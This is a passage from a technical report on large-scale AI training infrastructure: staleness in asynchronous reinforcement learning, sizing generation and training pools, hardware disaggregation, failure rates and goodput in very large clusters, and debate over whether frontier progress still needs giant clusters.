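With four equal weights, the effective share is 1. With weights of 1, 1, 1 and 5, it is 64 / (4 × 28), or 0.57, so the four samples are worth about 2.3 fresh ones. In PipelineRL, some tokens were many updates old, yet the effective share was similar to that of a conventional run with only eight updates per round of rollouts. The damage therefore depends on how far the model has changed between versions, and the number of versions is not enough to measure it.

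Training can collapse if the model changes too much between weight transfers. *GAC* (2026) reports frequent collapses when models of 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters trained on moderately or very stale rollouts with standard GRPO-style updates. In tests on Llama models, *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found that runs became unstable when the number of steps between weight transfers, multiplied by the learning rate, exceeded an approximate limit. By that rule, a developer who sends new weights half as often must also halve the learning rate. But a lower learning rate can merely postpone a collapse, so a short test may make an unstable setting look safe.

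The simplest protection is to throw away old rollouts. By default, RollArt drops any that began more than one version ago. Allowing rollouts to be up to six versions old made steps at most 1.22 times as fast, and a limit of two already slowed later learning slightly. But long rollouts are the most likely to be old. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) warns that filtering by completion time can favour short answers, and Hu and colleagues argue that the longest rollouts are often the most valuable because they contain the most complex reasoning. RollArt can also start more environments than it needs and stop the slow ones. This made rollouts up to 1.62 times as fast, but it is open to the same objection. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with RollArt still reached its target score sooner than with competing systems, so any such bias did not cancel the gain in that test.

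Newer methods are designed to discard less data. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates updates made while the model is generating a rollout from those made while the finished rollout waits in the buffer. Its filter rejects more rollouts when the buffer is full, choosing them by their combined staleness. On mathematics tasks, the filter improved results over unfiltered training and kept most of the time saved. *Stale but Stable* (2026) keeps the old data but puts a tighter limit on how far the most mismatched tokens can push the update.

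### Different answers to a rollout that outlasts its model

The published systems differ mainly in what they do with unfinished rollouts when new weights arrive. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) continues them with the new weights, as RollArt does. AReaL controls staleness mainly by limiting how many new rollouts may start, according to *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That paper's method lets each generator finish a small batch before switching weights, so no rollout mixes versions of the weights.

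DORA keeps several versions of the model running in the generation pool. A rollout always finishes with the version that started it, while new rollouts use the latest one. As an old version's rollouts finish, DORA moves the remaining ones and their key-value caches onto fewer chips, then loads newer weights onto the freed chips. It cannot retire a version until all of that version's rollouts have finished, so one extremely long rollout can eventually hold up the pool.

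| System | Unfinished rollouts when new weights arrive | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| RollArt, Gao and colleagues | Continue on the new weights unless too old | Steps 2.05 times as fast, 32 billion parameters | Synchronous training with independent environments and scoring |
| PipelineRL, Piché and colleagues | Continue on the new weights | Learning about twice as fast, 7 billion parameters | A simulated system that generates rollouts for 32 updates at a time |
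| *LlamaRL* | Stop and resume in a later round | Up to 10.7 times as fast, 405 billion parameters | Systems like DeepSpeed-Chat, which share chips between jobs |
| DORA, Hu and colleagues | Finish on the old weights | Up to 2.12 times the throughput | Synchronous training |

The gains depend heavily on the baseline. Meta's own survey of earlier systems lists DeepSpeed-Chat with models of up to 65 billion parameters, so it was a weak baseline at 405 billion. A gain of about a factor of two over well-implemented synchronous training is more realistic.

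### Sizing the pools

If the trainer uses 100 million tokens per update and finishes an update every 100 seconds, the generators must supply a million tokens per second. If each generator (one copy of the model) produces 2,000 tokens per second, the trainer needs 500 of them. With eight GPUs per copy, the pool would have 4,000 GPUs.

The new weights also have to reach the generators. One terabyte is 8,000 gigabits, so a link of 100 gigabits per second takes 80 seconds to send it. That fits within the 100-second update, but the weights still arrive 80 seconds late. If each of the 500 generators fetched its own copy over the link, the transfers would take 11 hours. RollArt avoids this by sending one copy to a store near the generators, which then fetch it over faster local links.

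Transfers can take far longer than they would at the link's full speed. Gao and colleagues needed 29.6 seconds to send the 61 gigabytes of a 32-billion-parameter model over 200-gigabit Ethernet. At full speed, the link could have carried them in 2.4 seconds. With the same inefficiency, the one-terabyte transfer would take 16 minutes. Meta shows that better engineering can remove most of this delay inside a cluster. In its system, each GPU sends its part of the model directly into the memory of the GPUs that need it, and terabyte-scale weights reach thousands of GPUs in about two seconds. Between distant pools, the link's speed still limits the transfer. RollArt avoids most of the waiting by continuing to generate during the transfer. For the 32-billion-parameter model, sending and loading the weights took 157 seconds, but the generators waited for only 9.6 seconds.

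Long rollouts can upset this balance. Suppose each generator produces 40 rollouts at once at 50 tokens per second each, and the average rollout has 10,000 tokens. An average rollout then takes 200 seconds, or two updates. If the model learns to reason at greater length and the average length doubles, each rollout needs about twice as much memory for its key-value cache. A generator may then have room for only 20 rollouts, which would halve its output to 1,000 tokens per second. The trainer would then need 1,000 generators instead of 500, or it would be idle half the time.

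Longer rollouts also increase staleness. Piché and colleagues calculate maximum staleness as the time to generate the longest rollout divided by the time per update, rounded up. A rollout of 100,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second takes 2,000 seconds, during which the model is updated 20 times. Waiting for tools also increases staleness. With 40 turns and a 10-second wait at each, even the average 10,000-token rollout takes 600 seconds instead of 200 and spans six updates. Adding chips to the training pool increases staleness further, because updates finish faster and more of them occur during each rollout.

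Alibaba's largest published run with RollArt shows how hard it is to size the pools correctly. It used more than 3,000 GPUs to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for Qoder, the company's coding product. The run had five generation GPUs for every training GPU, but the trainer still spent up to 62 per cent of an iteration waiting for rollouts. The longest iteration took an hour and a half. The longest answer in each step was five to nine times the average length.

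This wait wastes only about 10 per cent of the cluster's GPU time, because the training pool, which is idle for 62 per cent of an iteration, contains just a sixth of the GPUs. Gao and colleagues estimate that removing the wait would shorten training by 22 per cent. They made the first 25 steps 1.66 times as fast by adjusting the sizes of the pools and the way generators reuse cached text. But the best sizes can change during a run. *ReFlow* (2026) argues that fixed pools are inherently inefficient because the demands of each stage shift as the model learns.

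### Splitting generation itself

A developer can divide generation further by giving reading (prefill) and writing (decode) separate chips. The reading pool processes the prompt and sends its key-value cache to the writing pool. Hadidi (2026), in *Should You Split Decode?*, calls this standard practice for serving models to users. RollArt can do the same for rollouts, with H800s for reading and H20s for writing. This split made the rollout phase 3 to 5 per cent faster for a conventional 32-billion-parameter model and 11 to 21 per cent faster for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. Both models did worst with three reading servers and one writing server, because the single writing server could not keep up.

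Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX is hardware for a finer split. According to NVIDIA (2026), an LPX rack has 256 chips with a combined 128 gigabytes of very fast on-chip memory and 40 petabytes per second of bandwidth. The rack could in principle read its entire memory about 300,000 times per second, compared with about 65 times for a Rubin GPU, which has 288 gigabytes and about 19 terabytes per second in Hadidi's figures. But the LPX rack holds so little that a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would fill eight racks, leaving almost no room for key-value caches, which grow with every token.

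NVIDIA therefore splits the work within each layer. Rubin GPUs process the prompt and handle attention, the part of the model that uses earlier text and needs the key-value cache. The LPX chips run the feed-forward or expert part, whose weights have a fixed size. The company claims up to 35 times as much throughput per megawatt for trillion-parameter models, but the product is aimed at fast interactive services.

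The split requires extremely short links when tokens are generated quickly. In DeepSeek-V3, each new token has to cross between the two pools 116 times. At 1,000 tokens per second, the speed NVIDIA describes for future services, this leaves 8.6 microseconds per crossing, including the computation. The 6.5-microsecond network delay that Araujo and colleagues measured would use up most of that, so the pools would have to be almost side by side. At 50 tokens per second, the limit would be a much easier 172 microseconds per crossing.

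Hadidi modelled the finer split and found no robust advantage over separating only reading and writing. He gave both designs the same power budget and optimised the chips and pool sizes for each. In 579 of 768 combinations of text length and speed target, the two were within 9 per cent of each other, which he treats as too close to call. The finer split led by more than that in 101 cases, but only 18 of those leads remained when he allowed finer adjustments to the simpler design's pool sizes. These are modelled results, and Hadidi has worked for two chip companies, although he wrote the paper independently. ByteDance reports using the finer split in production on nearly 10,000 GPUs. This shows that the design works at scale, but not that it beats the best alternative on the same budget.

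Hadidi's results and the claims for LPX both concern users who are waiting for an answer. In training, nobody waits for an individual rollout, so a developer can generate many at once and care mainly about total output. Fast chips could still help with the few longest rollouts. At 1,000 tokens per second, the 100,000-token rollout would take 100 seconds instead of 2,000, and would span one update instead of 20.

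### When the model changes but the hardware stays

The value of specialised hardware depends on how future models are designed. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (Tschand, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly the best division of work between pools can change. Many new models limit how much earlier text most of their layers read for each token. Only 12 of 108 layers in Nemotron 3 Ultra and 10 of 60 in Gemma 4 31B still read all of it. The memory needed by the other layers no longer grows with the length of the text, so their attention can also run on chips like LPX, and the two pools exchange data much less often.

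The researchers, most of whom work at Nvidia, tested this on eight B200 GPUs that they had adjusted to imitate such a system. This setup produced 31 to 56 per cent more tokens per unit of energy than the best GPU-only arrangement. In their model of Rubin GPUs combined with LPX, the new division reached up to 3.6 times the throughput of the one Nvidia describes. The same hardware remained useful after the model design changed only because its owner could move the boundary between the pools.

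Hadidi reaches a similar conclusion about buying early. In his model, hardware chosen for one future but used in another lost a median of 36 per cent of the requests it could have served within its speed targets. Redistributing the work and resizing the pools on the same hardware reduced the loss to 9 per cent. *FluidGPU* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) goes further by assigning individual GPU operations to different chips. In its tests, 45 per cent of reading operations and 57 per cent of writing operations ran faster on an L40s than on an A100, so neither chip suits a whole phase. The system achieved up to 2.3 times the throughput of earlier ways of splitting the work, though on at most 16 GPUs.

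A generation pool can also become idle when a developer returns to pre-training. Thirty-two H20s have about the same arithmetic throughput as five H800s, so they would add little to a pre-training run. The developer can use them to serve customers instead, if there is enough demand. RollArt reports that its system offers limited benefit on identical chips, or when a method requires fresh rollouts at every step.

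Separate pools also make failures harder to diagnose. The generators and the trainer run different software, so they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when they have the same weights. One batch may contain rollouts from several versions of the model. The environments also add errors. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) points out that a crashed container can give a rollout a bad score that the model didn't earn but still learns from. The Solar team filters out such rollouts. It also found that short rollouts dominate at the start of a run because they finish first, and it chooses its batches to correct for this.

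### Developers that have described separate pools

In the most relevant public example for large models, Meta reports using LlamaRL's separate groups of GPUs during the later training of Llama 3, on models of up to 405 billion parameters. Meituan used DORA on thousands of accelerators to train LongCat-Flash-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model with about 500 billion parameters, and reports rollouts up to 6.2 times as fast. Alibaba's Qoder run is the clearest production example of giving the pools different hardware as well as different jobs.

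Smaller developers have adopted similar designs. Upstage, a South Korean company, runs training and generation for Solar Open 2 on separate GPU pools. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes how Prime Intellect sends new weights to a separate generation pool while rollouts are in progress, and discards any rollout generated across too many versions of the weights. Separate pools are therefore an established way to run reinforcement learning on up to several thousand chips. There is less evidence for giving each pool a different kind of chip, and most of it comes from Alibaba.

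## Which design wastes least when chips fail, differ or come and go

Synchronous training makes every chip depend on the others, so a single fault can stop the whole run. While Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, unexpected faults interrupted the job 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*. Lockwood, in notes on the reliability of large systems, attributes 148 of these interruptions to faulty GPUs, 72 to the GPUs' memory, 54 to software bugs and 35 to network switches and cables. Meta also stopped the job 47 times for planned work, but it still ran 90 per cent of the time. If these 466 stops caused all the lost time, the average loss was about 17 minutes per stop.

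Nvidia gives a similar figure for AI data centres in general. It claims that failures, restarts and badly configured racks waste about 10 per cent of a site's power (TechRadar, *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*).

### Why larger clusters stop more often

If chips fail independently, a cluster's failure rate grows in proportion to its size:

time between failures in the cluster = time between failures per chip / number of chips

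Llama 3's training run on 16,384 GPUs had 419 failures in 54 days, or one for every 5.8 years of chip time. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every 30 minutes, and one of 1.2 million chips would have one every two and a half minutes.

The waste also depends on how long each failure holds up the cluster. If the cluster runs for an average time F between failures and then loses a time R, a rough estimate of its goodput is:

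goodput = F / (F + R)

With Llama 3's 17-minute stops, goodput would be about 65 per cent at 100,000 chips and 13 per cent at 1.2 million. A developer can raise goodput by making failures rarer, recovering faster, or limiting how much of the cluster each failure stops. Meta has worked on all three while keeping its copies of the model synchronised. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo concentrates on the third, by letting each learner continue when another breaks.

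### Google's simulation of 1.2 million chips

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares this choice to one in the design of distributed databases. When parts fail, a system can either keep every copy identical or keep running. Decoupled DiLoCo keeps running, unlike synchronous training, which keeps the copies identical.

To measure the difference, the team simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average, a rate they call aggressive. At that rate, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. Each failure removes a whole "slice", the block of chips around the broken one, until the slice is ready to return.

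The table gives the goodput of the three kinds of system in the simulation. In plain data parallelism, everything stops until the missing slice is back in service. An elastic system pauses for tens of seconds to rearrange itself, then continues with fewer chips. In Decoupled DiLoCo, only the affected learner pauses.

| System | 150,000 chips | 300,000 | 600,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
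| Plain data parallelism | 72% | 57% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 80% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 learners | 94% | 88% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| 4 learners | 96% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 96% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

Eight learners sharing 1.2 million chips behave like eight separate clusters of 150,000. Each has a failure every three and a half minutes and reaches 88 per cent goodput, the same as an elastic cluster of 150,000 chips. The team's rule of thumb is that M learners have about the same goodput as one elastic cluster with 1/M as many chips.

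In Google's announcement of the system, Douillard's chart compares the 88 per cent with 27 per cent for data parallelism. The elastic system's 58 per cent is a fairer comparison, because Google's Gemini team had already described elastic training in 2025. Eight learners do 1.5 times as much useful training as the elastic system in the same time, and more than three times as much as data parallelism.

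The results imply that the plain system loses 60 to 86 seconds to each failure and the elastic system loses 19 to 29 seconds. The simulated chips fail almost six times as often as Llama 3's did, but the plain system recovers more than ten times as fast. With Llama 3's actual failure rate and recovery time, goodput at 1.2 million chips would be even lower (13 per cent), so the simulation is not especially unfavourable to synchronous training.

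Its main weakness is the assumption that failures are independent. A software bug or a power cut can stop several learners at once, and the table does not allow for that. The claimed "zero global downtime" means only that at least one learner was always running.

The team simulated clusters of up to millions of chips but physically used only thousands. They trained real models, reducing the batch in proportion whenever the simulation removed a slice, and learners that had been away came back with out-of-date weights. Under the simulated failures of a 1.2-million-chip cluster, a 5-billion-parameter model trained with eight learners scored 69.8 on text and 58.6 on vision, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for elastic data parallelism. The experiment gives good evidence that such interruptions do little harm to a small model, but the goodput figures still need a test on a large cluster.

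More learners would raise goodput further but somewhat reduce model quality. Going from eight learners to 16 raised goodput from 88 to 93 per cent in a simulation of 1.2 million chips, but the scores of a 2-billion-parameter model fell from 55.4 to 53.9 on text and from 36.6 to 35.1 on vision. The team expect these drops to be smaller with larger models and longer training.

### How Meta made Prometheus more reliable

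*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the infrastructure behind Meta's Muse models. According to ServerNews, which reports on Meta's account, the first phase of Prometheus began with about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 chips. Over the following year, Meta cut this to about 11, and it is aiming for two. Almost any fault that sends a job back to its last saved state counts as an interruption, so the chips often survive one.

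Converting the figures to chip time makes it possible to compare them with Llama 3 and with Google's simulation:

| Cluster | Interruptions per day per 8,000 chips | Chip time per interruption | Time between interruptions with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus at first | 1,000 | 8 days | 7 seconds |
| Google's simulation | 22 | 1 year | 5 minutes |
| Prometheus a year later | 11 | 2 years | 10 minutes |
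| Llama 3 | 3.8 | 5.8 years | 30 minutes |
| Prometheus target | 2 | 11 years | 58 minutes |

The 99 per cent improvement largely reflects how unreliable the new cluster was at the start. Even afterwards, Prometheus had about three times as many interruptions per chip as Llama 3, although Meta may have counted them differently. The failure rate Google assumed in its simulation also looks less extreme in the table, since it is only twice Prometheus's interruption rate per chip.

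Part of the difficulty comes from the larger racks. Meta's H100 servers tightly linked eight GPUs, while its Blackwell systems link 72, using more and longer connections. Hardwareluxx counts 5,184 signal links in each group of 72. ServerNews says that Meta had to manage more than 600,000 connections, about as many as 8,000 GPUs would have, and that a slight loss of signal quality makes links drop and reconnect repeatedly. Meta now monitors the connections continuously and, before putting new systems to work, stress-tests them to find weak links.

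Meta's eight spare GPUs in every 72 also help, because one failed GPU could otherwise stop training across the rack. A failure still interrupts the job, but a spare takes over at once, so the job resumes sooner. At the current rate, 64 working GPUs have an interruption about every 11 days, so a rack's spares would last about three months even if every interruption destroyed a chip and nobody replaced any. Keeping spares leaves 11 per cent of the chips idle. This is easier to accept at a site that is short of power, because an idle GPU draws much less power than a working one.

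Meta reports that, with these measures, goodput was above 85 per cent in the pre-training of Muse Wonder, its latest model, and above 90 per cent in its reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether these figures include the spares. If they don't, including them would lower 85 per cent to 76 per cent. Google's 88 per cent is not directly comparable with Meta's 85 per cent, because Google simulated a cluster without spares and counted missing slices as waste.

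After a fault in one copy of the model, the other copies repeat the step, which takes about 20 seconds in Meta's large runs, and continue. With 100,000 chips and an interruption every ten minutes, repeating steps would waste at most 3 per cent of the time. A run on 1.2 million chips would be interrupted every 52 seconds and could waste up to 38 per cent. If Meta meets its target of two interruptions a day per 8,000 chips, that maximum falls to 7 per cent. A synchronised run of a million chips is possible, but it requires hardware several times more reliable than Prometheus was after its first year.

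Google's simulation does not include Meta's system, which the Decoupled DiLoCo Team mention as related work. But by the calculation above, repeating a 20-second step wastes about as much as the simulated elastic system loses per failure, so the elastic results are a reasonable guide to how Meta's system would perform.

### Working on with one chip missing

When a developer sets aside a copy of the model because one chip has failed, the healthy chips running that copy sit idle. With about 128 GPUs per copy, as in Llama 3, one failure can idle about 127 healthy GPUs. NVIDIA describes an experimental method, nonuniform tensor parallelism, that would keep the healthy GPUs in use.

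Suppose eight GPUs share the arithmetic of each layer in one copy of the model, and one fails. The system returns to the last saved state and divides each layer among the remaining seven. Each GPU then has a seventh more work, so that copy would take about 14 per cent longer per step, and every other copy would have to wait for it. NVIDIA's solution supplies the seven GPUs with extra power so that they run faster until the eighth returns. The system also has to redistribute the parameters, but it can do this during the backward pass and the exchange of gradients, which often slows the healthy copies by less than 1 per cent.

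The method suits large racks best, because the loss of one GPU in 72 adds only 1.4 per cent to the work of each of the others. It could in principle let a developer use most of the GPUs that Meta holds in reserve. But the racks need enough spare power and cooling for the boost. Meta runs its GB200s below their maximum power, so the chips have some room to speed up, but their racks may lack the power or cooling to support it. Most frontier models also use a mixture of experts, for which tensor parallelism is less suitable, and NVIDIA is still researching an equivalent method for these models.

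The method saves the chips' time after a failure, but it also doesn't reduce the time lost to restarting, because the job still goes back to its last saved state.

### Mixed chips and the cost of waiting

Even identical chips do not always run at the same speed. Tom's Hardware reports that midday temperature changes altered throughput by 1 to 2 per cent in the Llama 3 run. Speed differs far more between chip generations.

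The Decoupled DiLoCo Team tested eight learners, four on TPU v5p chips and four on another type of TPU, probably the v6e. The paper's results table and Google's announcement both list the v6e, but the paper's main text lists the v5e. The team gave the learners different numbers of chips to allow for differences in memory. The slowest learner still ran 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and the team added another 10 per cent of artificial variation.

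| How the learners combined their work | Goodput | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Continue as soon as one is ready | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Continue after one, with a short grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The grace window lets more learners join each merge. Without it, every chip was busy but the model was much worse, so goodput alone can be a misleading measure of waste. Adding the window restored the model's quality and kept the whole gain in goodput, so the run completed about a fifth more steps in the same time.

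The test used a 2-billion-parameter model and 26 billion tokens, far from frontier scale. The scores for waiting are identical to those the team reports elsewhere for an ordinary run without failures, so the team probably reused them. That would be reasonable, because chip speed does not affect the result if every learner waits for the rest.

A more serious problem is that giving mixed chips equal shares of work, and making the faster ones wait, is a weak way to run a synchronous system. In a cluster with equal numbers of GB200s and GB300s, equal shares would waste about 15 per cent of the chips' time, close to the 16 per cent loss in Google's test. Dividing the batch according to speed would remove nearly all of this waste. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper mentions Sailor, software that searches for such divisions automatically.

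Mixed hardware is therefore a strong argument for independent learners only when differences in speed are hard to predict or change too quickly for the developer to keep redividing the work. However, independent learners save engineering effort because each can run software tuned for its own kind of chip. Google also points out that new chips do not reach every site at once, so a developer could add them to a run as they arrive.

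### Chips that are available for part of a run

A developer may have chips that are free only at certain times, such as at night, when fewer customers use its models. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team tested whether a training run could borrow them. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens with four permanent learners, while up to 12 more joined and left in a cycle meant to resemble day and night. The total amount of training was fixed, so the extra chips could only make the run finish sooner.

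The best possible result is easy to calculate. The run did half its work with only the permanent learners, which takes half the original time. If the borrowed chips add a fraction s to the capacity, the other half of the work goes 1 + s times as fast:

relative training time = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + s)

Doubling the capacity (s = 1) therefore reduces the total time to 0.75. Even unlimited extra chips could not reduce it below 0.5.

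| Extra capacity | Best possible time | Decoupled DiLoCo | Data parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 300% | 0.625 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Decoupled DiLoCo matches the best possible time in every row. The match is so close that the reported times probably exclude any time lost when learners join, in which case they show what the design allows rather than how a real cluster performed. Borrowing chips did not noticeably reduce quality. Text scores were between 60.7 and 61.3 with borrowed chips and 60.6 without them, and the loss rose by at most 0.23 per cent.

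With data parallelism, the borrowed chips made training slower unless they more than doubled the capacity. The model's state has to reach the new chips before they can start, and all the other chips wait during the transfer. After that, each gradient exchange has to reach the new sites over links not reserved for it.

A new learner in Decoupled DiLoCo also needs the model's state, which it copies from another learner in the background. The state is three times the size of the model, because it includes the optimiser's two running averages. As long as the copy arrives within 24 steps, no learner has to wait. For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per number, the state is 6 terabytes. Copying it within 24 ten-second steps requires a link of 200 gigabits per second, three times the bandwidth a learner normally uses to send its fragments.

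On that same link, a data-parallel run would stop for four minutes whenever a site joined. On the 28-terabit links that a synchronised run of this size would have between its sites, the transfer would take less than two seconds. Data parallelism does poorly here mainly because the connection is slow. This result applies to spare chips in distant places, but applies much less to those in the next building, which could join a synchronised run almost as easily.

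### Where each design comes out ahead

A run split among eight learners may need more computation to produce an equally good model, so goodput alone does not show which design wastes least. Dividing the goodput of eight learners by that of an elastic synchronous system gives the extra computation the learners can use before they lose their advantage. The first and last columns below come from Google's simulation at one failure per chip per year. Prometheus had half as many interruptions per chip, so the same results would apply to a cluster twice as large if recovery took the same time.

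| Chips at the simulated failure rate | Chips at Prometheus's rate | Extra computation eight learners can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 300,000 | 11% |
| 300,000 | 600,000 | 20% |
| 600,000 | 1.2 million | 36% |
| 1.2 million | 2.4 million | 52% |
| 2.4 million | 4.8 million | 100% |

How much extra computation eight learners need is uncertain. Google's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo found almost no difference in quality with eight learners, but Charles and colleagues' results for the earlier version imply a penalty of about 25 per cent more computation at 2.4 billion parameters. Eight learners waste least at every cluster size if there is no penalty, but with a 25 per cent penalty they do so only once the cluster reaches between 600,000 and 1.2 million chips, assuming Prometheus's rate of interruptions.

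The largest single jobs that OpenAI and Meta have described used 75,000 to 98,000 chips. At 100,000 chips and Prometheus's failure rate, an elastic system that loses 29 seconds per failure would reach about 96 per cent goodput, and a run split among eight learners would reach about 99 per cent. Meta reported a lower figure, 85 per cent. If failures that stopped the whole run caused all of the lost 15 per cent, splitting the run into eight could cut the loss to about 2 per cent. The saving may be smaller, because the 15 per cent may include other delays and Meta already confines many faults to one copy of the model.

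A developer with identical chips, a fast network and a run of this size therefore has little reason to give up synchronous training. This mostly holds across several sites too, because the run can drop the copies at a failed site and bring them back quickly over the same fast links. Independent learners become a strong option at around a million chips, unless hardware becomes much more reliable. They are already a strong option for chips that are behind slow links or that come and go too often for a synchronous run to keep adjusting.

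Reinforcement learning is less vulnerable because the chips that generate rollouts do not wait for one another. If one of 500 generators fails, the pool loses 0.2 per cent of its output and some unfinished rollouts. Only a failure in the training pool stops the updates. In Alibaba's production run, that pool had a sixth of the GPUs, so at equal failure rates it would stop a sixth as often as a synchronous cluster of the same total size. This may partly explain why Meta reports higher goodput for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. As developers devote more of their computation to reinforcement learning, a larger share of their chips can fail without stopping the rest.

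## Whether progress still depends on the largest clusters, and what follows for its pace

Training with independent learners saves the most time at around a million chips, so its importance depends on whether developers need runs that large. Glenn Lockwood (2026) argues in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that they do not. He worked on the design of training clusters at Microsoft and now works for VAST, a data storage company. The May 2026 article reproduces a short conference talk that he had 90 minutes to prepare. He calls it a mixture of fact, extrapolation and opinion, and leaves the audience to tell them apart.

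### Lockwood's argument

Lockwood begins with GPT-4, whose success in March 2023 convinced Microsoft and OpenAI that a far larger computer would produce a far better model. Microsoft announced the computer in May 2024. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 and shut it down in July. Lockwood does not name the model, but it is clearly GPT-4.5, because in *GPT 4.5*, his notes on that model, he quotes the same remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and makes the same price comparison with GPT-4o.

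A few months before GPT-4.5, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. People welcomed o1 much as they had welcomed GPT-4, although Lockwood believes it took a smaller computer and less effort to train. He concludes that progress now comes from better methods rather than sheer size.

Lockwood also says long runs are hard on the people who manage them. Brand-new chips and network parts fail in ways nobody has seen before, so skilled engineers have to watch the run day and night. The model itself can go wrong beyond repair after weeks of training. A very large cluster can help by shortening the run, since 100,000 GPUs can in principle do in three days what takes 10,000 a month. But he no longer thinks such clusters are essential, and he attributes the continued building mostly to sunk costs.

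His inferences often go further than his facts:

| Fact | Lockwood's inference | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 within five months | Very large models are not worth the trouble | The cost of serving the model could explain the withdrawal |
| GPT-4.5's input tokens cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o's | GPT-4.5 needed about 120 GPUs per copy, against eight for GPT-4o | Output tokens cost only ten times as much, which would suggest 80 |
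| Microsoft mentioned no second giant computer, and OpenAI released no video about the difficulty of training o1 | OpenAI trained o1 on a smaller, older computer | Companies often keep such details secret |
| In his data on a couple of dozen production runs, many took only hours or days | Developers now avoid long runs | The sample may include few frontier models |
| Microsoft bought the Wisconsin site for its Fairwater supercomputer in 2023 | The largest sites are mostly sunk cost | Developers have signed very large contracts since |

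Lockwood also describes GPT-4.5 as the product of one giant supercomputer, but in his own notes he quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, who said that the compute "was not available as part of one cluster" and that OpenAI had to train across several. GPT-4.5 is therefore an early example of joining clusters, and its poor reception is not evidence about single large clusters in particular.

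### What GPT-4.5 gained from its size

Lockwood thinks scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more compute and data, failed at this point. Later figures suggest that the laws held, but that developers had found a cheaper way to improve their models.

The figures come from Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, who is Anthropic's chief science officer. He compared models' pre-training loss, which reinforcement learning does not affect, with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these numbers for OpenAI's models:

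| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, probably mostly because its pre-training run was larger. The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored about 15 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost no change in loss.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, also found that scaling had worked. The post extrapolates from Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which have 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to show how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as this trend predicts for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute.

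OpenAI could still have been disappointed with GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes the company thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI's staff also said that a shortage of some kinds of data now limited them more than a shortage of compute.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute

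OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers had typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on the training that follows it, but the methods behind reasoning models let them cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance.

In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could now spend $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training. On the original budget, tripling the later training for an extra $4 million was at least as useful as tripling the pre-training for an extra $400 million.

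OpenAI could have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it would have needed more experiments, more training tasks and more time. Epoch AI thinks competition, especially from Anthropic's coding models, made OpenAI unwilling to wait. This is an outside interpretation, but it explains the smaller run without assuming that larger models had stopped improving.

Epoch AI's evidence supports Lockwood's view of the years before GPT-5. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, although the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, a rate that would make them 56 times as large over the same period. Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute than most but did not clearly beat its rivals. Epoch AI also found that the best score on its index started rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around when developers turned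 to reasoning models.

Epoch AI did not expect developers to keep making gains with so little extra compute. By one estimate, they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 per cent of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, and tripling it would then take almost as much compute as tripling the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It also noted that OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

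### How much compute the models of 2026 used

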